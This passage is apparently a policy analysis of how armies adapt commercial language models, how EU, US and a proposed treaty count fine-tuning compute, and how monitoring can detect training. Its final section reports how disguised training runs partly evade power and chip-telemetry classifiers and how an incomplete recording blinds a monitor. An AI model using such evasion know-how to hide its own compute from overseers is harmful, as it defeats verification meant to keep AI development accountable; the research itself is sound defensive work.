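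One of the three requests led to a winning bid. In November 2024 a likely PLA organisation invited bids for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease in online data, and by December a Beijing company had won first place. In another request, a shipbuilding research institute sought a tool to collect feedback on a model's answers through an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. That is possible, but many other developers copy OpenAI's interface so that customers can switch models without rewriting their software.

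The first purchase documents to mention DeepSeek's models date from February 2025, a month after R1's release. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references. She counted some documents more than once, so the number of documents is lower.

McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, reviewed thousands of AI-related purchase documents from three years of PLA records. Their April 2026 account gives examples of what the units wanted:

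- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a practice network for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and be capable of "intelligent attack".
- In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.
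- A further document sought a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

A supplier could meet several of these requests by building software around an unmodified DeepSeek model. Commanding unmanned vehicles would take much more work, since the supplier would have to connect the model to the vehicles and test it with them.

The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100 chips in May 2025 wanted to use them with Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-70B. DeepSeek-70B is probably the model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion weights, on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory chose a four-month-old base model with American pre-training and Chinese post-training, and a government that traced the original training run would have identified Meta as the developer.

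In July 2024 another unit asked for ten million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier who could provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 chips. Core hours usually count ordinary processor cores, so the figure does not show how much AI training the unit planned.

McFaul and Bresnick cannot tell from these documents how widely the PLA uses language models or American chips. A request may not lead to a contract, a delivery or a working system, and public documents seldom cover those steps. McFaul and Bresnick favour export controls, which gives them a reason to stress military demand, although they acknowledge that many of the documents require Chinese technology. They promised a fuller study in the months after April 2026.

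### American models on military networks

In November 2024, days after the reports about ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, then announced Defense Llama. Scale said it had fine-tuned Llama 3, then less than seven months old, on military doctrine, the laws of war and Defense Department policy, and that the model was available on controlled government systems. The announcement shows that Scale was offering the product, but not how much soldiers used it.

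The Pentagon has since relied heavily on hosted models. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages that The Intercept had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". The Pentagon had blacked out much of the text.

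In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and lets staff upload files and build custom assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

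These additions are mostly access and scaffolding. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that months of security testing preceded the launch. In February, Albergotti (2026) had reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI was offering the military the same ChatGPT as everybody else, with the standard safeguards. OpenAI may have changed the model since, but the described features do not require training the model for military use.

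The evidence of use is much better than in the Chinese cases. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that staff must run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complains that GenAI.mil can't connect to an inbox or build agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). This official pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and claims to finish in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. Different models may account for some of that difference, but the complaint is about missing tools. Other users may have had more tools, since a photograph with the article shows a Pentagon team teaching sailors to build agents in July.

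Commercial models also run on classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticizes the Pentagon for releasing virtually no details of the contracts. The best-known classified product is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets.

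Anthropic's models were the first to become established there, but the Pentagon ordered their removal in early 2026 after a dispute over permitted uses. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Maven had switched months earlier. He added that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own policy, so his account of their preferences deserves some caution.

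Palantir's replacement of the model in Maven shows that a system's military purpose may depend little on a particular model. Maven's purpose stayed the same because it came from the software, the data and the people using it. A rival that judged Maven only by following Anthropic's training runs would have been watching the wrong company within months. The model's version could also change at any time, because the supplier of a hosted model can substitute a newer one.

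### Training on classified data

So far, models on classified networks have read secret documents but have not been trained on them. Some have helped analyse targets in Iran without that training, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified material. Earlier contracts had allowed such training only for older image-recognition models. Under the plan, each company would bring in a copy of its model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified data such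 as commercial satellite images.

This would be a purpose shift in the full sense, because it would change the model's weights. It would also make access to information harder to control. An administrator can block a user's access to a document in a searchable store, but can't easily remove one report from a model trained on thousands. A user with a lower clearance might then extract information from a report they weren't allowed to read.

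The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that training on classified data has begun, but it could start a classified project without telling the public, so its silence is weak evidence either way. If the training used a modest number of chips in accredited government buildings, a foreign government would have little to observe. That government might have learned more from the official's remarks in March than it could from monitoring the data centres.

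### Whether a developer can limit a later purpose

Meta's ban did not stop the PLA's researchers, because Meta had published the weights. Anthropic kept control of its weights, so its dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of how far a developer can restrict its model's use.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon also ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems.

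Anthropic sued under two laws and has had opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic disagrees with the ruling and is considering a further appeal.

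A developer can therefore restrict its own model, but it can't prevent an army from using another one. Albergotti reports that Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and removed some restrictions from the models themselves. For a customer with several suppliers, one company's refusal causes delay and expense. In this case, about a tenth of the classified work was still running on Anthropic's models more than six months after the order to remove them.

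The appeals court's reasoning also gives armed forces a reason to prefer open-weight models, which a supplier can't restrict after release.

OpenAI's contract suggests that a developer may have more influence during negotiations. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract amendment, obtained by The Intercept, in which the Pentagon asked for specialised models with "minimal refusal rates". The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help plan an attack or choose targets. OpenAI says that the wording came from an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Pentagon removed it.

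The record is unclear. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI has not published the full contract. TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI* says that the later agreement still refers to models for particular missions, though large parts are blacked out.

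By OpenAI's account, it kept one change of purpose out of a contract. If the document was in fact final, the company had agreed to make a derived model on its own machines, using a change that needs little training. Either way, a foreign government could not have learned of the request by monitoring OpenAI's data centres. The public learned of it roughly seven months later, through a lawsuit.

### How the cases came to light

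Outsiders learned about ChatBIT and the radar-jamming work from academic papers, about NORINCO's intelligence model from a patent, and about the PLA's interest in DeepSeek from purchase notices. The US Army team and EdgeRunner published accounts of their own models. None of this information came from monitoring a training run.

This does not prove that monitoring would have missed them. No international body watches training runs, and an intelligence agency that spotted a purpose shift would probably keep the discovery secret, so the public record may not show how often, if ever, agencies detect one. The cases themselves are stronger evidence that monitoring would have missed them, because some involved no further training and ChatBIT's training was tiny compared with the runs that existing thresholds cover.

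The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any adaptation that an armed force has kept secret. Suppose armed forces have made 100 adaptations, 80 for office work and 20 for weapons or cyberattacks, and disclose 40 of the office adaptations but only one of the others. Outsiders might then conclude that about 2% of adaptations are for weapons or cyberattacks, when the true share is 20%.

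Researchers disclose their work to build a reputation, suppliers do so to advertise, and the Pentagon does so because it wants millions of staff to use GenAI.mil. A secret cyber unit has none of these motives. Even when a project is known, nearly all its details can stay secret. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes an Air Force laboratory that had paid more than $100,000 to a company working on generative AI. When the journalists requested records of a test, they received whole pages of redactions.

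All the cases come from China and the United States, which reflects where analysts and journalists have looked more than what other countries are doing. Disclosure can also be slow. The ChatBIT paper was public for more than four months before Reuters reported on it, and the details of the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts took 14 months to become public.

One genuine case is enough to establish that commercial models have been adapted for military use. But because of selection bias, the known cases are a poor guide to how common such adaptations are, what they are for and how well they work.

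The table gives the time from each model's release to the first dated record of its adaptation. A purchase notice comes at the start of a project and a research paper near the end, so the times are not directly comparable.

| Case | Base model | Who adapted it | What they added | Time since release | Evidence of use | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianji, 2023 | ChatGLM for the chatbot; possibly others | DataExa | Training on military data, by its own account | About 7 months | Company claims | Company publicity |
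| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama-13B, version unclear | Academy of Military Science and two universities | Fine-tuning on 100,000 dialogues | 11 or 16 months | None | Academic paper |
| Radar jamming, 2024 | Llama 2 | AVIC researchers | Links to reinforcement learning agents | About 15 months | Simulation only | Academic paper |
| Intelligence model, 2024 | ChatGLM | NORINCO institute | Proposed fine-tuning, search and prompts | Version unclear | None | Patent |
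| Tuotian models, 2024–25 | DeepSeek models, later including R1 | TRS | Specialised versions | Under 2 months for R1 | Seller suggests PLA universities are customers | Annual report and press release |
| DeepSeek-based systems, 2025 | DeepSeek models | Suppliers, at the request of PLA units | Mostly scaffolding, judging by the requests | From about 1 month | Requests only | Purchase notices |
| Sixteen H100s, 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | PLA laboratory | Unclear | About 4 months for DeepSeek-70B | Request only | Purchase notice |
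| Defense Llama, 2024 | Llama 3 | Scale AI | Fine-tuning on doctrine, law and policy | Under 7 months | Company said it was available to government users | Company announcement |
| GenAI.mil, 2025–26 | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Google, OpenAI and xAI | Secure access and scaffolding | No fixed age | Users describe regular work | Official announcements and interviews |
| Maven and other classified systems, 2026 | Claude, then ChatGPT and Grok | Palantir and the developers | Scaffolding and access to secret data | No fixed age | Officials confirm use | Officials' remarks and court cases |
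| Training on classified data, 2026 | Not announced | AI companies, with the Pentagon | Planned training on secret data | Not applicable | Plan only | Unnamed official |

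## How laws and proposed treaties count later training

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that use training compute to single out powerful AI models, and MIRI has drafted a treaty that would limit training worldwide. Each text has to define what counts as training, and the definition determines whether fine-tuning adds to the original model's compute total, whether it creates a duty for the person who does it, and whether the new model's purpose matters.

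### A running total for the original developer

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from attack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

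The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count a model's total training compute. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and the compute used to generate private synthetic training text, even text the developer discards. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, so a developer that began below the threshold has to keep adding to the total.

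This can matter for a model near the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under it. Post-training that used a tenth as much would bring the total to about 1.07 × 10²⁵, just over it. The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, which is enough to put either total on the other side of the threshold.

When counting a model's training compute, providers may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any "teacher" model used in distillation, so they need not count the training of DeepSeek-V4's specialised teachers towards the final model. The same would apply to a military teacher.

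Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had advised the Commission on what to count in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. They recommended including all computing that directly changes a model's weights, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. One of them is Lennart Heim; a year earlier, he and Koessler had argued for counting only pre-training. Erben, Negele and colleagues acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year before, because reasoning training and synthetic data had since weakened the link between pre-training and capability. They also warn that companies now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

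### When somebody else changes the model

The European Commission treats an organisation that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the base model's training compute.

If the modifier trains all of the weights, the number of weights cancels out and only the amount of text matters:

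new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to add about 670 billion. ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues probably came to about 50 million tokens, less than 1/13,000 of the required 670 billion.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing went into the base model and can't estimate it, the guidelines provide two fallback limits. If the base is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²².

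The Commission chose a relative limit because larger models take more computing to train on the same text, and it did not want to penalise people for modifying smaller ones. It accepts that few modifications reach the limit today and expects more to do so as later training grows. The rule would miss a military chatbot but cover Cursor's Composer 2.5, a tool for programmers. By the company's figures, Composer's training used more than five times as much computing as the base model, or about 17 times the limit.

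Even above the limit, most modifiers have to document only their own changes and data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way for developers to build on existing models without too much paperwork. The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk, because the modifier must then notify the Commission and assess the new model's risks.

The rules are less clear for fine-tuning through a hosted service. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and control of the weights is an important factor. If the original developer controls them, the customer's training might count towards the developer's running total.

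The Commission's test for models covers changes in generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but not purpose. Turning a civilian model to military work would therefore not meet the test unless it also changed one of those three things. By contrast, the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission cites, allows a product to count as new after changes to its "performance, purpose or type".

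### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". The exemption remains in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as revised in July 2026.

Recital 24 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, covers systems whose purpose changes. An army that uses a civilian system for defence is outside the Act, whether or not it modifies the system. If a police force later uses a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must ensure that the system complies. A supplier that sells the same system for both civilian and military use must also comply, but the army's use of it remains exempt.

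EU lawmakers therefore foresaw that commercial models could be turned to military use and deliberately left this unregulated. Recital 24 of the AI Act explains that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. These are sensible reasons for an EU market law, but the result is that the Commission can follow a model through all of its commercial training and have no say over its military use.

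The EU AI Act's military exclusion applies to AI systems, which are finished applications, and does not mention general models. A company that sells a general model in the EU therefore keeps its duties as a provider even if some of its customers are armies. An army that modifies the model for its own use would probably have no such duties, however much computing it used, because it is not supplying the result commercially. It is less certain whether a contractor that sells a derived model to a defence ministry would have them.

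Under the Act, changing the intended purpose of a high-risk civilian system after it has passed its assessment can count as a "substantial modification", regardless of the computing involved. The Act defines intended purpose by what the supplier writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so this rule would not reveal a purpose that a dishonest supplier leaves out.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate about constitutional law, notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. A system that searches intercepted messages for signs of a terrorist attack could fall under either.

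### American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

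California's SB-53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They must also publish a report before they offer a new frontier model to others. These duties apply to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the law's threshold, so they do not apply to a small team that fine-tunes another company's frontier model.

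In California, a model's purpose matters only if it affects the harm the model might do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the risks that the law counts as catastrophic, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention. Some military models might pose such risks, but one that summarises intelligence reports or plans deliveries probably would not.

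New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill used a narrower standard of liability than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. That would make it harder to blame a developer for a purpose somebody else later gave the model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. It therefore took some account of abilities inherited from a teacher model, which the EU's count largely ignores.

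President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Of the rules discussed here, that lower threshold came closest to linking the amount of computing to the subject of the training.

That same month, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Controlling weights is a more direct response to the military use of commercial models than counting training runs, because an army needs the weights to fine-tune a model on its own machines. But the rule exempted open-weight models, which were the base for nearly all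 the known Chinese military projects.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, so its limits are much lower. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits in its proposed treaty, which would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from an international body, which could monitor and pause them. Owners would also have to register clusters of more than 16 H100 chips.

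MIRI's proposed treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. People could keep using existing models, including those above the general limit, and train them further up to that amount. If the treaty added later training to the original total, nobody could legally fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, which MIRI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The separate limit is only 2% of that model's original compute. The EU would let a modifier use a third of the original compute before treating the modifier as a provider.

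MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late, whereas they can estimate training compute in advance. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, and MIRI argues that this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

It also expects a fixed limit to become more permissive. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and thinks that the recent trend is faster. If the treaty took two years to come into force, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then produce a model that would take

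3² × 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

with today's methods. That is more than MIRI's estimates for either gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-R1. The treaty would restrict research on better methods to slow this trend, and monitors would check that approved runs used only methods from before the agreement. They would be checking how a model learns, which need not reveal what it is for.

One obvious objection is that these limits are too low. MIRI accepts that a low limit could sacrifice a huge amount of value, that small runs are harder to notice than large ones, and that a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Erben and colleagues instead favour a threshold that selects the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. This suits a regulator that wants to supervise leading companies, while MIRI's approach suits one that fears a single dangerous model from anybody. MIRI's case for such low limits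 depends on how serious and how close that danger is.

MIRI isn't committed to these exact numbers and would allow exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. To apply the exceptions, monitors would again have to judge what a model is for. A model that steers a delivery van has much in common with one that steers an unmanned military vehicle, so monitors would need to know more than the size of the training run.

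### Sixteen chips under each rule

The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory asked for would provide about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP a month. EU and California law would not normally apply to a Chinese military laboratory, but its project shows how far apart the limits are. The times below assume continuous use and count only the laboratory's own computing.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Time for sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
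| California's limit for frontier models | 10²⁶ | About 520 years |
| EU limit for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 52 years |
| EU limit for modifying a systemic-risk model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 17 years |
| EU limit for modifying DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Nearly 6 years |
| MIRI's ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | About 5 years |
| MIRI's ban on post-training | 10²³ | About 6 months |
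| EU limit for modifying the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 | 5.2 × 10²² | About 3 months |
| EU limit for modifying another general model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²² | About 2 months |
| MIRI's requirement for approval and monitoring | 10²² | 19 days |

The 17-year figure also applies if the modifier knows that the base model took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the time is longer if it took more. But the same chips could reach the EU limit in a few months if they were used to modify an old or small model.

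MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at their full rated speed for 16-bit numbers. The table's figure of five years is based on 40% of that speed. At the even lower speeds that Denain and Wu consider realistic, the chips would take three to seven weeks to enter MIRI's monitored range, and 20 to 46 years to reach the limit that the table puts at 17 years.

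The number of chips alone would not bring the laboratory under MIRI's registration rule, which applies only above sixteen chips. Its training would still need approval once it passed 10²² FLOP, assuming the approval rule treats fine-tuning like any other training run.

### What a lower limit would cover

MIRI chose a limit of 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident, but it would still cover a lot of ordinary work. The Commission's guidelines list eight widely used models that are small by current standards. Most have between 600 million and 2.6 billion weights, and the largest has 3.8 billion. Training each one took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so all eight would have needed approval and monitoring under MIRI's proposal.

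The Commission faced the same problem when it decided which models to call general. Its earlier draft used several examples below 10²³ FLOP, but these turned out to be research models from universities and non-profits. The Commission decided that the law should not cover models of this kind, and changed its proposed threshold to 10²³ FLOP.

A low limit also creates many cases to review. A company with 16,000 H100s could complete 1,600 runs of 10²² FLOP in a month. An inspector looking for one military adaptation among them would have to examine the data or question the staff, because the runs would all be the same size.

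Yet even MIRI's limit is too high to cover the best-documented military models. EdgeRunner's final training run took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the amount that would require approval. The company did more than 40 runs, so it might have exceeded the limit if the treaty counted their combined compute. The limit is over 2,500 times the compute used to fine-tune ChatBIT, so a rule that covered ChatBIT would have to apply to anyone who trained a model on a single H100 for three hours.

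An army that only builds scaffolding around a commercial model stays below any training threshold, however low.

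## What studies of monitoring show

A limit on training can be enforced only if somebody can check what the chips are doing. A government watching a rival would want to know whether anyone is training a large model, whether anyone is fine-tuning a model on a few chips, what the resulting model is for, and how people use it. Researchers have tested sensors that can detect training, including small fine-tuning runs. They have mainly proposed, rather than tested, ways to determine a model's purpose and use, and most of these proposals need the rival's cooperation.

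### Detecting a large training run

The broadest plan is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways for one state to check another's AI activities:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which could record what each chip does.
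2. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips.
3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, which measure the chips from outside.
4. Programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Each state's own intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues call these methods layers because a state that defeated one would still face the others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, though their effectiveness is unclear. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more research and testing.

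The plan by Baker and colleagues covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would provide 250 times the chip time that the PLA laboratory's sixteen H100s would supply in a month. They chose this scope partly to avoid intruding on small users, and partly because checks based on sampling and approximation struggle to tell a small violation from noise. One rule they consider would limit advanced models specialised for military purposes. A treaty could express this as a limit on training data, such as data about weapons, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

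A power meter on the cable into a data centre might be enough to detect large training runs. In these runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, has no such rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, borrowed a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

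A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that runs all the time. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that did only inference would set off about three false alarms a day. By combining a whole day's readings, Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87% of runs even against the most effective disguise they tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, an operator using that disguise needed 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model.

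These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed them with a meter on a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. The method is also designed to ignore small fine-tuning jobs. The simulated data centre always runs four of them in the background, which together get 5% of peak power, and Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold with those jobs running.

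A meter is useful only in a data centre that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They would track chips from the factory onwards, which they think would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Even a data centre with 5,000 chips would have more than 300 times as many as the PLA laboratory wanted.

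Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in every monitored data centre and a jointly trusted data centre that could check sensitive records without revealing them. Their estimate is encouraging because they assumed difficult conditions, including training spread over small sites and AI use by armies and intelligence agencies. But it depends on cooperation, because they think a state acting alone can't reliably learn the details of another state's computing. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed more widely about verification built into chips. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale,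 while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

### Detecting a small adaptation

Sensors on individual chips can detect much smaller jobs. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for inferring from such measurements what kind of computation a chip is running.

NVIDIA chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. They trained a classifier to distinguish training from all other work, including inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. It was 98.2% accurate, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work. The training runs included LoRA fine-tuning, so the method can detect the kind of adaptation that a meter for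 large training runs would miss. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% on a type of chip the classifier had not been trained on.

Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised runs, which the researchers designed knowing how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Rahman works for MIRI, which has proposed a treaty that would need this kind of monitoring, but he and Tajdari published their code and invited others to try to defeat the classifier.

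The readings pass through software that the owner of the chip controls. A cloud company can trust them when it checks a customer, because the company owns the machines. A foreign government could trust them only if the chips had reporting hardware that their owner could not falsify, which Rahman and Tajdari leave for others to build. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements that could indicate how heavily somebody is using a chip when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. Such measurements would be less informative than a classification of the work.

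An inspector could avoid relying on a chip's own reports by clamping a probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update, which occurs in training but not in inference, leaves an especially recognisable pattern in the current. From five-second recordings of one NVIDIA H200, their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models not in its training data. When training was disguised using the most difficult of four methods to detect, the classifier caught 48% to 88% of it, and an additional test for the weight update raised that to at least 98%.

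Both classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that recorded the permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. On one H200 running a very small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within a day of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

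That result depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have known something was wrong. When the recording was incomplete in another way, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of failing. Inspectors could have found that fault by running known training and checking whether the alarm went off.

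These experiments are good evidence that small fine-tuning runs are physically detectable at the chip. Kimpson used the same type of chip as Gargiulo and Kulp, hosted by the same company, so their probes still need to be tested on other hardware. None of the experiments showed that fine-tuning can be distinguished from pre-training. Rahman and Tajdari put all training in one category, and every training example that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was a form of fine-tuning. In the simulated data centre, fine-tuning has a slower rhythm (0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second) than other training (0.5 to 1.5), but the ranges overlap, and the researchers did not test whether they could tell the two kinds of job apart.

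Even perfect detection of training jobs would flag many ordinary ones. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs, 100 of which train models. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, measured on 30-second periods, hold for whole jobs, the company would flag 99 of the 100 training jobs and about 300 others. Even after ruling out all the false alarms, it would not know which of the 99 training jobs were military, if any.

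Kimpson's method would work best at a site where the rules ban all training. If the rules allow commercial fine-tuning, the method would probably not flag military fine-tuning that uses the chip in the same way.

Access is an even greater obstacle for a rival. Somebody has to attach a probe to each chip and protect it from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require continuous on-site monitoring. A foreign government could get that access only under an agreement, and only at sites it knew about.

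Measuring a whole building's power use is less intrusive but makes small jobs easier to hide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computing could be hidden from a power reading, whatever the work is. As an invented example, suppose inspectors can account for the power of a 100-megawatt data centre to within 1%, leaving one megawatt unexplained. Sixteen H100s, with their share of servers and cooling, would draw about 16 kilowatts, or roughly a sixtieth of the unexplained power. Baker and colleagues doubt for the same reason that analogue sensors could verify small-scale use of advanced models. They think chip features and network taps might do better, because those could record the code and data directly.

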